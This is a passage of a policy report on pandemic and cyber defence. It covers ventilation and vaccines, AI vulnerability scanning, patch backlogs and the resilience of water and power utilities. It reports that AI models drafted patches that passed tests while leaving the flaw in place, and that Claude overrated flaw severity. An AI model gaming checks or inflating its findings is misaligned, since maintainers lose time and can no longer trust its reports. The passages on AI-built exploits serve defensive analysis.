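### Cleaner air and better masks

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus in indoor air. They work for almost any airborne disease, even before anyone knows there is an outbreak. A portable filter for one room usually costs a few hundred dollars at most and arrives within days. Changing the ventilation of a country's schools, offices and hospitals takes years, because owners normally replace such equipment only when it wears out. The earlier ranking of four defences therefore assumed this would take eight years.

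*Far-UVC*, a kind of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, has performed very well in the best laboratory tests. In 2022 British and American researchers tested it in a room-sized chamber, where it removed 98% of the live bacteria from the air within minutes, even while the researchers kept adding more. This does not prove that fewer people would fall ill, but there is some evidence from a hospital in Lima that ultraviolet light reduces infections. Researchers there piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals became infected when the air was untreated, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps on the ward were on.

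Cleaning the air in a building does not protect people from catching the disease elsewhere. During a measles epidemic in 1941, schools near Philadelphia with ultraviolet lamps in their classrooms had far fewer cases than schools without them. Later trials elsewhere did not reproduce this result, probably because the children also met on school buses and at home. Lamps in half of a city's buildings may therefore prevent much less than half of its infections. Air cleaning also does little to protect people from someone coughing at close range.

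*Respirators* protect people wherever they go. Unlike a loose surgical mask, a respirator seals against the face, and the common N95 type filters out at least 95% of very small particles. A reusable rubber respirator with replaceable filters costs around $30 and can last for years. A country could give one to each of five million nurses, power workers and lorry drivers for about $150 million, not counting storage and spare filters. If it waited until an outbreak, it would compete with other countries for the same stock. Stored respirators also decay, so someone has to check and replace them.

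How well people wear masks matters as much as how well the masks filter, and stockpiled masks protect few people unless they are willing to wear them properly. In a large trial in Bangladesh during COVID-19, free masks and encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% of adults, but confirmed illness fell by only about 9%. The trial does not show how well respirators would protect trained workers, because most of the masks were surgical and more than half of the people in the villages still went without.

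### Vaccines and drugs within 100 days

In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine was approved 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund that leads much of the work, planned to spend $3.5 billion over five years on this and related goals.

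Work done in advance has to account for most of the time saved. Viruses belong to families whose members resemble one another, so scientists can develop and test a prototype vaccine for each family, then change the part that is specific to a new virus when one appears. Regulators can agree beforehand on what evidence they will need, and factories can practise switching products.

Researchers at Imperial College London used a model to estimate that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths, or 11 million with more factories and stronger health systems as well. Both estimates assume a vaccine that works. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV after more than 40 years, and an attacker might choose or design a virus for which existing prototypes are useless.

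Even a vaccine on day 100 could be too late if nothing else slowed the disease. Infections that double every five days would grow from one case to about a million in 100 days. If masks, cleaner air and other measures stretched the doubling time to 20 days, the 4,000 infections in the city with sewage monitoring would grow to 128,000 by the time the vaccine was ready. The 64,000 in the city without monitoring would grow to about two million. A government that pays only for fast vaccines is relying on other measures, which it has not funded, to slow the disease until the vaccines are ready.

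Factories also have to make a finished vaccine in bulk, and Glennerster and colleagues blame this step for most of the delay during COVID-19. The Belfer Center proposes a reserve of private factories, laboratories and computing power that the government could call on in an emergency. It is modelled on US airlines' agreement to lend aircraft to the military. The reserve would probably cost less than keeping public factories idle, but a company might have trouble dropping its other customers at short notice.

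Drugs can help before a vaccine exists, especially if doctors already use them for something else. In March 2020 British researchers began testing existing drugs in hospitals across the country. By mid-June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. New drugs take longer: Paxlovid reduced hospital admissions and deaths by almost 90% in its main trial, but American regulators did not authorise it until December 2021, and patients had to start it within days of their first symptoms. Viruses can also become resistant to drugs. The Belfer Center wants major hospitals to keep contracts and staff for drug trials permanently in place, which would make the British success easier to repeat.

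### Using AI for defence

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to help detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million, only £100 million of it public money. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will also work with the lab.

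Scientists can use the credits to run AI models, but not to buy freezers, pay nurses or build a vaccine factory. How much the laboratory can test and build outside a computer will therefore probably depend on the £100 million of public money. The credits' cash value is hard to judge because companies charge customers more than it costs to run the models. The arrangement also makes a public defence partly dependent on companies whose products may add to the threat, though the laboratory will be an independent non-profit and will not regulate those companies.

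AI could shorten the search for a treatment and help identify unfamiliar viruses in sewage data, a task for which human experts are scarce. It will do less to speed up the slowest steps, because trials still have to wait for patients to fall ill or recover, and factories still have to bottle the medicine. The laboratory would achieve more if it spent some of its money on those steps, for example by helping regulators prepare for medicines designed with AI, which it already plans to do.

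The Belfer Center gives another reason to build these defences, which it calls deterrence by resilience. If a country can detect an outbreak quickly, trace its source and treat the sick, an attacker has less to gain. This could deter a government that wants a military advantage and fears retaliation. It is less likely to deter a small group that wants to kill as many people as it can, or to prevent a laboratory accident. Sewage monitoring, respirators and vaccines would save lives in those cases too, so a government could find them worth buying even if it doubts they would deter an attack.

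## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them

One fix to a widely used program can protect every computer that runs it, and a company can send it out overnight, faster than most defences against disease can work. But people first have to find the flaw and write the fix, and then install it, and AI has sped up finding flaws much more than installing fixes.

### From a flaw to a protected hospital

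Suppose a hospital displays X-rays with a free program, and a flaw in the program could let an outsider take over the hospital's computers. First, someone has to find the flaw and confirm it is real, usually by making the program fail. The finder then reports it privately to the program's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code. They write a patch, a change that removes the flaw, and release it in a new version. Finally, the hospital installs that version.

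AI has helped most with finding flaws. On an academic test called CyberGym, models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). AI can also reproduce the failure, draft the report and suggest a patch, though someone who knows the program still has to check all three. AI helps much less with installing patches. IT staff often have to test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require them to shut a system down for a while, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

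Attackers have fewer steps than defenders. They need to find a flaw and write an *exploit* (code that takes advantage of it), and AI helps with both. They don't have to keep the X-ray program working afterwards. They can also start from a published patch, because comparing the old code with the new code shows where the flaw was. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned 18 Firefox patches into eight working exploits, and its Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

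In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy published a fix for a free web program and within minutes saw strangers testing a live server for that exact flaw. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) also reports that AI agents could find the flaw when told only roughly what it was about. Maintainers have traditionally kept a flaw secret while they warned important users, and they now have less time to do so.

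### Project Glasswing's head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and Cloudflare, early access to Mythos Preview so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which let anyone read and reuse their code and often depend on volunteers.

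Companies that fixed their own software made fast progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs within about a month, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the improvement partly to its engineers' better methods for directing AI models and filtering out their mistakes.

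Open-source projects moved more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. One patched flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

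Anthropic expanded the programme in June. That month it also released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). By August, corporate security teams could use a newer Mythos model to check their own code.

The head start ended after about four months, when GLM-5.3 came out. By early September, Anthropic knew of 421 patches to open-source software that had resulted from its scans. Four months was long enough for a company with its own security engineers to fix many flaws, but not for volunteers to deal with thousands of reports. A hospital with two IT staff wasn't looking for flaws itself, so it benefits only when its suppliers release patches and its staff install them.

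### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts the open-source findings at each stage. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Claude models produced a candidate | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

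A *candidate* is a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet, so the first figure is not a count of vulnerabilities. The rows also don't form a simple sequence, because maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without outside review. Anthropic sends some reports this way at the maintainers' request.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of individual findings. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, 217 of them marked as fixed. Until a disclosure deadline passes, an entry shows little more than a coded fingerprint, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not changed the details.

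Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed the project since its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 findings with the 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in May, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

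Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches, almost three times the 217 in the ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that the 217 are a subset of the 629. Even the larger number is only 12% of the reports that maintainers had received. Some of those reports were recent, though, and maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes it.

Cornelißen also points out that neither count includes the flaws partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Those fixes could easily outnumber the ones in the ledger. In June, notable organisations published around 1,550 serious vulnerabilities, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Mythos, according to Epoch AI (2026). In July, Microsoft released fixes for more than 600, then a monthly record (Axios, *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026). But outsiders cannot tell how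 many of these came from Glasswing, because OpenAI runs a similar programme and many companies use models already on sale.

VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws are very dangerous, since attackers have used only two of the 442 that it traced to Anthropic. That figure is hard to interpret because attackers use only a small share of all published vulnerabilities, and a programme that fixed flaws before attackers found them would also produce a low number.

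VulnCheck's point about duplicates is weaker, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The ledger marked two findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Other people do sometimes find flaws first. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

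Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total, and a finding can count as confirmed even if the maintainers never intend to fix it. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

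### Forty-five reports for curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have published an unusually detailed account of receiving these reports. An early scan with Mythos produced five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities, but only one turned out to be real after hours of checking. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was unimpressed at first, concluding in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

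In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that want vulnerability reports without waiting for a person to check them. Anthropic recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with serious, verified reports (*OSS Scanner*, 2026). Curl joined, and on 5 November its maintainers received 45 reports in one email.

They agreed that five of the 45 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security risk, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong: the change it recommended would have created the flaw it described. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a maintainer had to read a long report and write the fix. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still not fixed.

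Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, credits the reports for their quality, since 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but says they classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The project may leave the service if the findings stay this trivial. Curl's experience may not be typical, because its maintainers have examined the code for decades and recently became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Curl also still has more serious flaws to fix. It had brought its October release forward by a few weeks because of one significant vulnerability, and fixed 21 lesser ones in the same version (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

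### Working through the backlog

Between VulnCheck's September and November counts, Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 findings. In that time, the ledger recorded 15 more fixes, or one for every 788 new findings. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629, or one for every 57 new findings.

The figure of 15 therefore reflects how the ledger records fixes more than how many flaws maintainers repaired. Finding is still far ahead of fixing on either count. Neither count shows how many users have installed the patches or how many dangerous flaws remain, since most of the new findings are unchecked candidates.

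Over the roughly two-month period, Anthropic's models produced an average of around 5,900 candidates a month, and maintainers released around 100 patches a month. The outside firms reviewed about 900 candidates a month, assuming they worked evenly over the seven months since the launch. In May, Claude rated 27% of its findings as high or critical, and the reviewers agreed with 62% of those ratings that they checked. The table uses these rates to estimate roughly what would help. It assumes that the rates stay the same and that, with a filter, only confirmed serious flaws go to maintainers.

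| Change | New candidates to review each month | Reviews each month | Monthly change in the review queue | Findings ready for maintainers each month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5,900 | 900 | +5,000 | 850 |
| Twice as many reviewers | 5,900 | 1,800 | +4,100 | 1,700 |
| Review only those rated serious | 1,600 | 900 | +700 | 560 |
| Both | 1,600 | 1,800 | −200 | 1,100 |

Doubling the number of reviewers barely slows the growth of the queue. Without a filter, the firms would need six to seven times as many reviewers to keep up. Reviewing only the findings that Claude rates as serious helps much more and costs almost nothing, but it would miss any dangerous flaw that Claude underrated.

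Neither change would get many more flaws fixed, because in every row of the table maintainers receive at least five times as many findings as they now patch. On 2 November they already had about 4,460 reported findings without a patch, which would take more than three and a half years to clear at 100 patches a month. The firms had also confirmed up to 4,100 findings but not yet reported them. Some of these will be duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

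A better filter would remove ordinary bugs as well as minor flaws. If maintainers everywhere accepted only 11% of findings as vulnerabilities, as curl's did, the 850 findings a month in the first row would shrink to about 95, which is close to the number they already patch. That share is probably too low for most projects, because curl is unusually well tested and nobody had reviewed its 45 reports before its maintainers did. But the estimate suggests maintainers could keep up with the real vulnerabilities if someone else removed the rest.

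Careful checking seems to get more flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service that checks every finding and attaches proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, compared with 12% of those that Anthropic reported. Cornelißen stands to gain from that comparison, and 120 reports are much easier to handle than 5,000. Still, a scanning company that checks its own findings spares volunteers work they never agreed to do.

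### After the patch is public

Attackers can cheaply use published fixes to attack users who have not yet received them, as Ament and colleagues found in their Firefox experiment. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out in September and October 2026. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited it.

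Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 setting up and testing the method, so a first attempt would cost a real attacker much more. They spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser without producing a working attack. The main implication is that software makers should keep security fixes private until they can deliver them to users. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but even that may be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build.

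*AI Openness* (Saini, 2026) describes companies that collect AI-discovered flaws, develop fixes in secret and deliver them to paying members before the public. This keeps the fixes away from attackers for longer, but it could leave a small hospital unprotected when a bank that pays for membership already has the fix.

For most organisations, the longest delay comes after a fix is released. The credit-rating company Moody's reported in October 2026 that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws published over the previous two years, so they reflect behaviour before Mythos. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* quotes an earlier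 Moody's figure of 59 days for flaws used in ransomware attacks, which suggests that companies patch somewhat faster when the danger is obvious.

Attackers exploit flaws much faster than defenders patch them. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of the flaw's publication (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers took three days on average to exploit serious flaws. But Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Investigators may sometimes miss AI's part in an attack, but slow patching would be dangerous even if attackers had no AI.

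Extra effort would help most in speeding up installation, which accounts for most of the delay. Suppose the makers of the X-ray program release a fix 19 days after the fix's code becomes public, the median for the Firefox patches that Anthropic studied, and the hospital takes another 87 days to install it. Attackers then have 106 days to use the flaw. If the makers release the fix within seven days, that falls to 94. If the hospital instead halves its own delay, it falls to about 62.

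### Remedies that take longer

Several measures would reduce the number of flaws or how long they stay unfixed. The lead times below are rough estimates of how long each measure would take to make a noticeable difference.

| Measure | What it speeds up or avoids | Who pays most | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated patching | Writing the patch | Software companies | Months, with expert checking |
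| Memory-safe languages | Many flaws never occur | Software companies | Months for one program, years for a whole system |
| Updates that install by default | Installation | Software companies, and users when an update fails | Months for ordinary computers |
| Supplier liability | Gives companies a reason to do the rest | Suppliers, then customers through prices | Three years or more |
| Paid help for maintainers | Checking, writing and releasing | Governments, AI companies and large users | Months to a year |

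Automated patching already works well under controlled conditions. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which computer systems had to find and fix software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

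Real software is harder to repair safely. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models from earlier in 2026 to patch six complicated vulnerabilities. A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking anything else in the program. Few patches passed. The models often blocked only some of the exploits, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place.

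Six difficult cases are too few for a general success rate, and newer models may do better. But a bad patch can be worse than none if maintainers believe it worked and stop looking. Results are better when a company's own engineers can check the work. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for scanning and fixing a company's own code, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November.

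**Memory-safe languages** such as Rust automatically block most memory errors. In the older languages C and C++, a program can accidentally write outside the memory set aside for it, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the computer. Most of the flaws whose details Anthropic has published so far are memory errors.

Google began writing much of the new code for its Android phone system in safer languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, even though Google left most of the old code in place. This worked because new code tends to contain the most mistakes, as engineers have had years to find the ones in old code.

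Rewriting old code used to be too expensive for most projects. By 2026, AI agents could translate a large program in weeks or months, work that might once have taken a team years. This makes rewriting realistic for software that is both old and exposed to attack, such as the code that opens image files. Engineers then have to show that the new program behaves like the old one, which is easiest with thorough tests. A rewrite can also introduce new mistakes, and it will copy design errors such as a missing password check. A company should therefore start with a few exposed components instead of translating everything.

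Installing updates by default would shorten the longest delay in fixing software flaws. Phones and browsers already install many security fixes automatically, but hospitals often turn automatic updates off because a bad update can stop essential equipment. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals had to postpone operations.

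A supplier can limit this risk by updating 1% of computers first and the rest a day later. Even with a week of such testing, hospitals would have the fix about 80 days sooner than the median in the Moody's data. They would still need offline backups for the occasional failure and other protection for equipment that cannot be patched.

**Supplier liability** addresses the incentives behind many of these delays. Software licences usually exempt the supplier from responsibility for damage, so the hospital bears most of the cost of a flaw that only the supplier can fix. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act became law in 2024, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. It will require companies that sell digital products to fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. EU countries also have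 until 9 December 2026 to let people claim compensation for injuries and some other harm caused by defective software.

The main objection to making suppliers liable for software flaws is that all large programs have them. A company that had to pay for every flaw might stop selling to hospitals, or raise its prices beyond what they could afford. A narrower rule would make suppliers liable only if they knew about a serious flaw and failed to fix it within a reasonable time. AI scanning makes that rule more demanding, because suppliers will know about many more flaws. The rule could also tempt a company not to scan, unless it covers flaws that a routine scan would have found.

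Liability is also poorly suited to volunteers. A maintainer who gives a program away earns nothing from the companies that build products on it, and might stop maintaining it if a court could impose damages. The EU act largely exempts free software that nobody sells, and makes companies responsible for the products they build with it. That gives those companies a reason to help pay to fix it.

**Paid help for maintainers** is the most direct way to reduce the backlog. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The Atlantic Council argues that AI companies must do more because their models are finding flaws faster than anyone can sort them.

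If an engineer costs $175,000 a year, $35 million would pay for 200 of them for a year. If each fixed one flaw a week for 45 weeks, they would produce 9,000 patches, about twice the number of reported findings that were still waiting in November. In practice, some of the money will go to other work, and a newcomer may need months to understand a program. Volunteers also have to trust the people whose changes they accept, because an attacker could offer to help too. That trust takes time to build, so funders should start before the next large batch of reports arrives.

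## Keeping power, water and hospitals running during an attack

The computer that runs a town's water pumps is harder to patch than a web browser, which its maker can update for every user overnight. The computer may be twenty years old, and its maker may no longer write patches for it. Even if a patch exists, installing it can mean stopping the pumps. Operators of such equipment therefore have to keep the service going while some flaws remain, and sometimes after an attacker has got in.

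### Computers that move things

*Operational technology* is the equipment that monitors and controls machinery. Small industrial computers called *controllers* do much of this work, such as opening valves and starting pumps. Utilities buy them to last for decades, while offices replace their computers every few years. Hospital scanners, which can cost more than a million dollars, may also be old enough to depend on a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports.

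An attack on operational technology can also physically damage equipment. In a US government test in 2007, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent over a network. A utility that loses a generator has to buy another one because it can't restore it from a backup, as a hospital can with lost records.

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly four in five serve 3,300 people or fewer. A utility of that size may have a handful of employees and no security specialist, so it relies on contractors to install and maintain its controllers. Advice alone is little use to a utility that has nobody to carry it out. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky propose stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both.

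### The attacks of July 2026

In late July 2026 hackers got into controllers at American water utilities over the internet and locked the operators out. They disabled controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone, according to Stanciuc's *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* (2026). The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued with the Environmental Protection Agency on 30 July, says utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. Some had flooding and some lost water pressure, which is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

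CISA later said that hackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in at least 12 states during July, and that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)), though people in the affected towns might disagree. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing group, reports that some utilities told customers to boil their water and had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period (*CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026)). Still, no region lost its water supply, so this was not a major incident. The real number of attacks may be higher, because CIRCIA's reporting rule is not yet in force.

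The FBI's notice doesn't mention AI. The evidence of AI use comes from a separate warning about a different make of controller, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which the National Security Agency published on 19 August with CISA, the FBI and two other agencies. Hackers were using AI-generated programs, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to study controllers in six sectors, including energy, water and food. The agencies think the hackers were probably preparing to cause disruption later. Neither document connects AI with the flooding and lost pressure in July.

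The August warning matters mainly because obscurity used to give industrial equipment some protection. An attacker had to spend a long time learning how a particular controller worked. The agencies say AI has dramatically reduced the skill and time this takes, though they give no figures. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published in April, shows that at least some attackers of this equipment have ties to a state.

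The agencies advise operators to list their controllers, install patches, take the controllers off the internet, restrict who can log in, watch for unusual activity, switch off functions they don't use and ask the manufacturer for help. This advice would have been sensible before AI chatbots existed, and most of the steps are close to no-regret measures.

### A limited window, with no dates

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (OpenAI). They warn of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" before AI-enabled attacks become far more common in the coming months, and name hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. Google also signed, according to *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (Coker, 2026).

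The letter asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. An operator that cannot patch a system without interrupting an essential service should protect the system some other way and check that the protection works. Governments should pay for defences at services that lack staff or money. AI companies should provide access to their models, "significant funding" and practical help.

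Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) points out that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. That is a serious weakness in a letter about urgency. The letter proposes judging progress by how many organisations are protected and how quickly they contain attacks, but sets no target for either. Many of the signatories also sell security products or AI models, and would gain customers if everyone followed their advice. They could still be right that the window is a matter of months, since estimates of how far open models lag in hacking are also in months.

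If the window is that short, an operator can finish only some of the work in time. Unplugging an exposed controller may take a day, while a large transformer takes years to arrive.

### Listing what must keep working

An operator should start by deciding what it has to protect. Joint guidance from Australia, the United States and other countries (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends finding the smallest set of systems that can deliver the essential service. The operator then asks its most important customers what they need and sets a target in measurable units, such as megawatts or gallons a day.

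Suppose a town normally uses 10 million litres of water a day, but could get by on 3 million for drinking, the hospital and the fire service. The pumps and disinfection equipment needed to supply those 3 million litres go on the list of essential systems, but the computer that prints water bills probably doesn't.

An inspector can test the list of essential machines by walking round the plant and asking what would happen if each machine stopped. The list is wrong if it omits a machine that turns out to be essential. The inspector should also phone the hospital to check that it agrees with the figure the utility has recorded for it.

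### Cutting connections

Most of the controllers attacked in July were needlessly exposed to the internet. Many were connected directly to a cellular modem, with no firewall or gateway in between, according to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026). Utilities use these modems so that engineers can check remote pumps without driving to them. Engineers could still do this if the connection went through a secure gateway.

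The modems can be hard to find. WaterISAC warns that contractors may have installed some without recording them, and that routine scans can miss them. Even utilities with mature security programmes were targeted. An inspector should therefore scan from outside, visit the sites, and compare the utility's mobile-phone bills with its equipment list. If a utility is billed for 14 data connections but knows of only 11 modems, for example, it may have three unrecorded ones.

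Some connections have to stay, so the next step is to keep an intruder in the office network from reaching the controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) distinguishes *separation*, where the two networks share no equipment, from *isolation*, the ability to disconnect the vital systems and keep running. It encourages operators to be able to run in isolation for three months. CISA launched a programme with the same name in May 2026, which asks American operators to plan for weeks to months of isolation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The programme is not binding, but Crowell & Moring expects courts, insurers and regulators to ask about it after an incident (*CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026).

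Operators can disconnect their systems in stages as a threat grows. The guidance describes a fictional electricity company that does this in five steps. It first stops staff from logging in from home. If the threat gets worse, it cuts the links between the office and the control network. It isolates its vital systems completely only in the last step. The company decides beforehand what will trigger each step, so staff don't have to debate it during an attack.

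Isolation can cause its own problems. Isolated systems miss patches, outside security staff can no longer monitor them, and employees may bring in an infection on a USB stick. The control network may also depend on the office network in ways nobody had considered, such as for checking passwords or setting clocks. Operators spread over a wide area may be unable to isolate their systems completely, and the guidance recommends strong encryption on the links they have to keep.

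The best way to inspect a plant is to disconnect its vital systems on a planned day and check whether it still meets its target. The operator should disconnect them all at once, because testing them one at a time can miss ways they depend on each other. A one-day test cannot prove that the plant would last three months, so the inspector should also count the stored chemicals, fuel and spare parts.

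### Working by hand

The FBI found that the harm in July depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. Manual operation also helped in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours, long before the companies had repaired their computers.

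Manual operation takes a lot of people, though. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a pumping station around the clock takes just over four employees working 40 hours each. A utility with 12 stations would need about 50. If it has ten, it can staff only two stations, and has to choose them in advance or arrange to borrow people from neighbouring utilities, which may be under attack too.

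The skills also disappear as experienced staff retire. Some younger operators have never run their plant without a screen, and some nurses have never worked with paper charts. An inspector should ask an ordinary night shift, rather than the most experienced engineer, to run the plant by hand all night. A hospital ward can work a shift on paper while a second team checks the drug doses against the computer.

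### What a spare transformer is worth

Operators also need spare parts for equipment that an attacker damages. Keeping spare controllers is cheap, as long as the utility has a clean copy of the program that runs on them. WaterISAC warns against letting a contractor hold the only copy. An inspector can test the copy by asking staff to load it onto a spare controller and use that controller to start a pump.

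Large power transformers are much harder to obtain quickly. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, quoted by Power Magazine, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for one, and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. By May 2026, the wait for high-capacity units was up to four years, according to analysts quoted by pv magazine (2026).

A power grid can lose transformers without a blackout. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 at a substation near San Jose, California, and grid operators avoided a major outage by routing power around it. Spare transformers matter when the damage is too extensive to route around.

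Suppose four identical transformers supply a region of 300,000 people, and any three can meet the full demand. An attack destroys three. Replacements take 128 weeks, while moving and connecting a spare takes eight. In the table, a week in which the region gets a third of its electricity counts as two-thirds of a week of outage.

| Spares held | Demand met in weeks 1–8 | Demand met in weeks 9–128 | Total outage, in full weeks | Outage avoided by the last spare |
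|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | One third | One third | 85 | – |
| 1 | One third | Two thirds | 45 | 40 |
| 2 | One third | All | 5 | 40 |
| 3 | One third | All | 5 | 0 |

With no spare transformers, each household would have electricity for about eight hours a day for almost two and a half years. The first two spares would each prevent the equivalent of 40 weeks without power per household. A third would not reduce the outages further, but it would restore the margin in case another transformer broke down. If replacements took four years to arrive, the first two spares would each prevent the equivalent of about 67 weeks without power.

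A spare may well be worth buying even if such an attack is very unlikely. Suppose it costs $10 million and lasts 40 years, or $250,000 a year without interest. If a 40-week outage cost the region $5 billion, roughly a quarter of what it would normally produce in that time, buying the spare would break even if the chance of such an attack were one in 20,000 (0.005%) a year. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the spare fits and that nobody destroys it along with the others.

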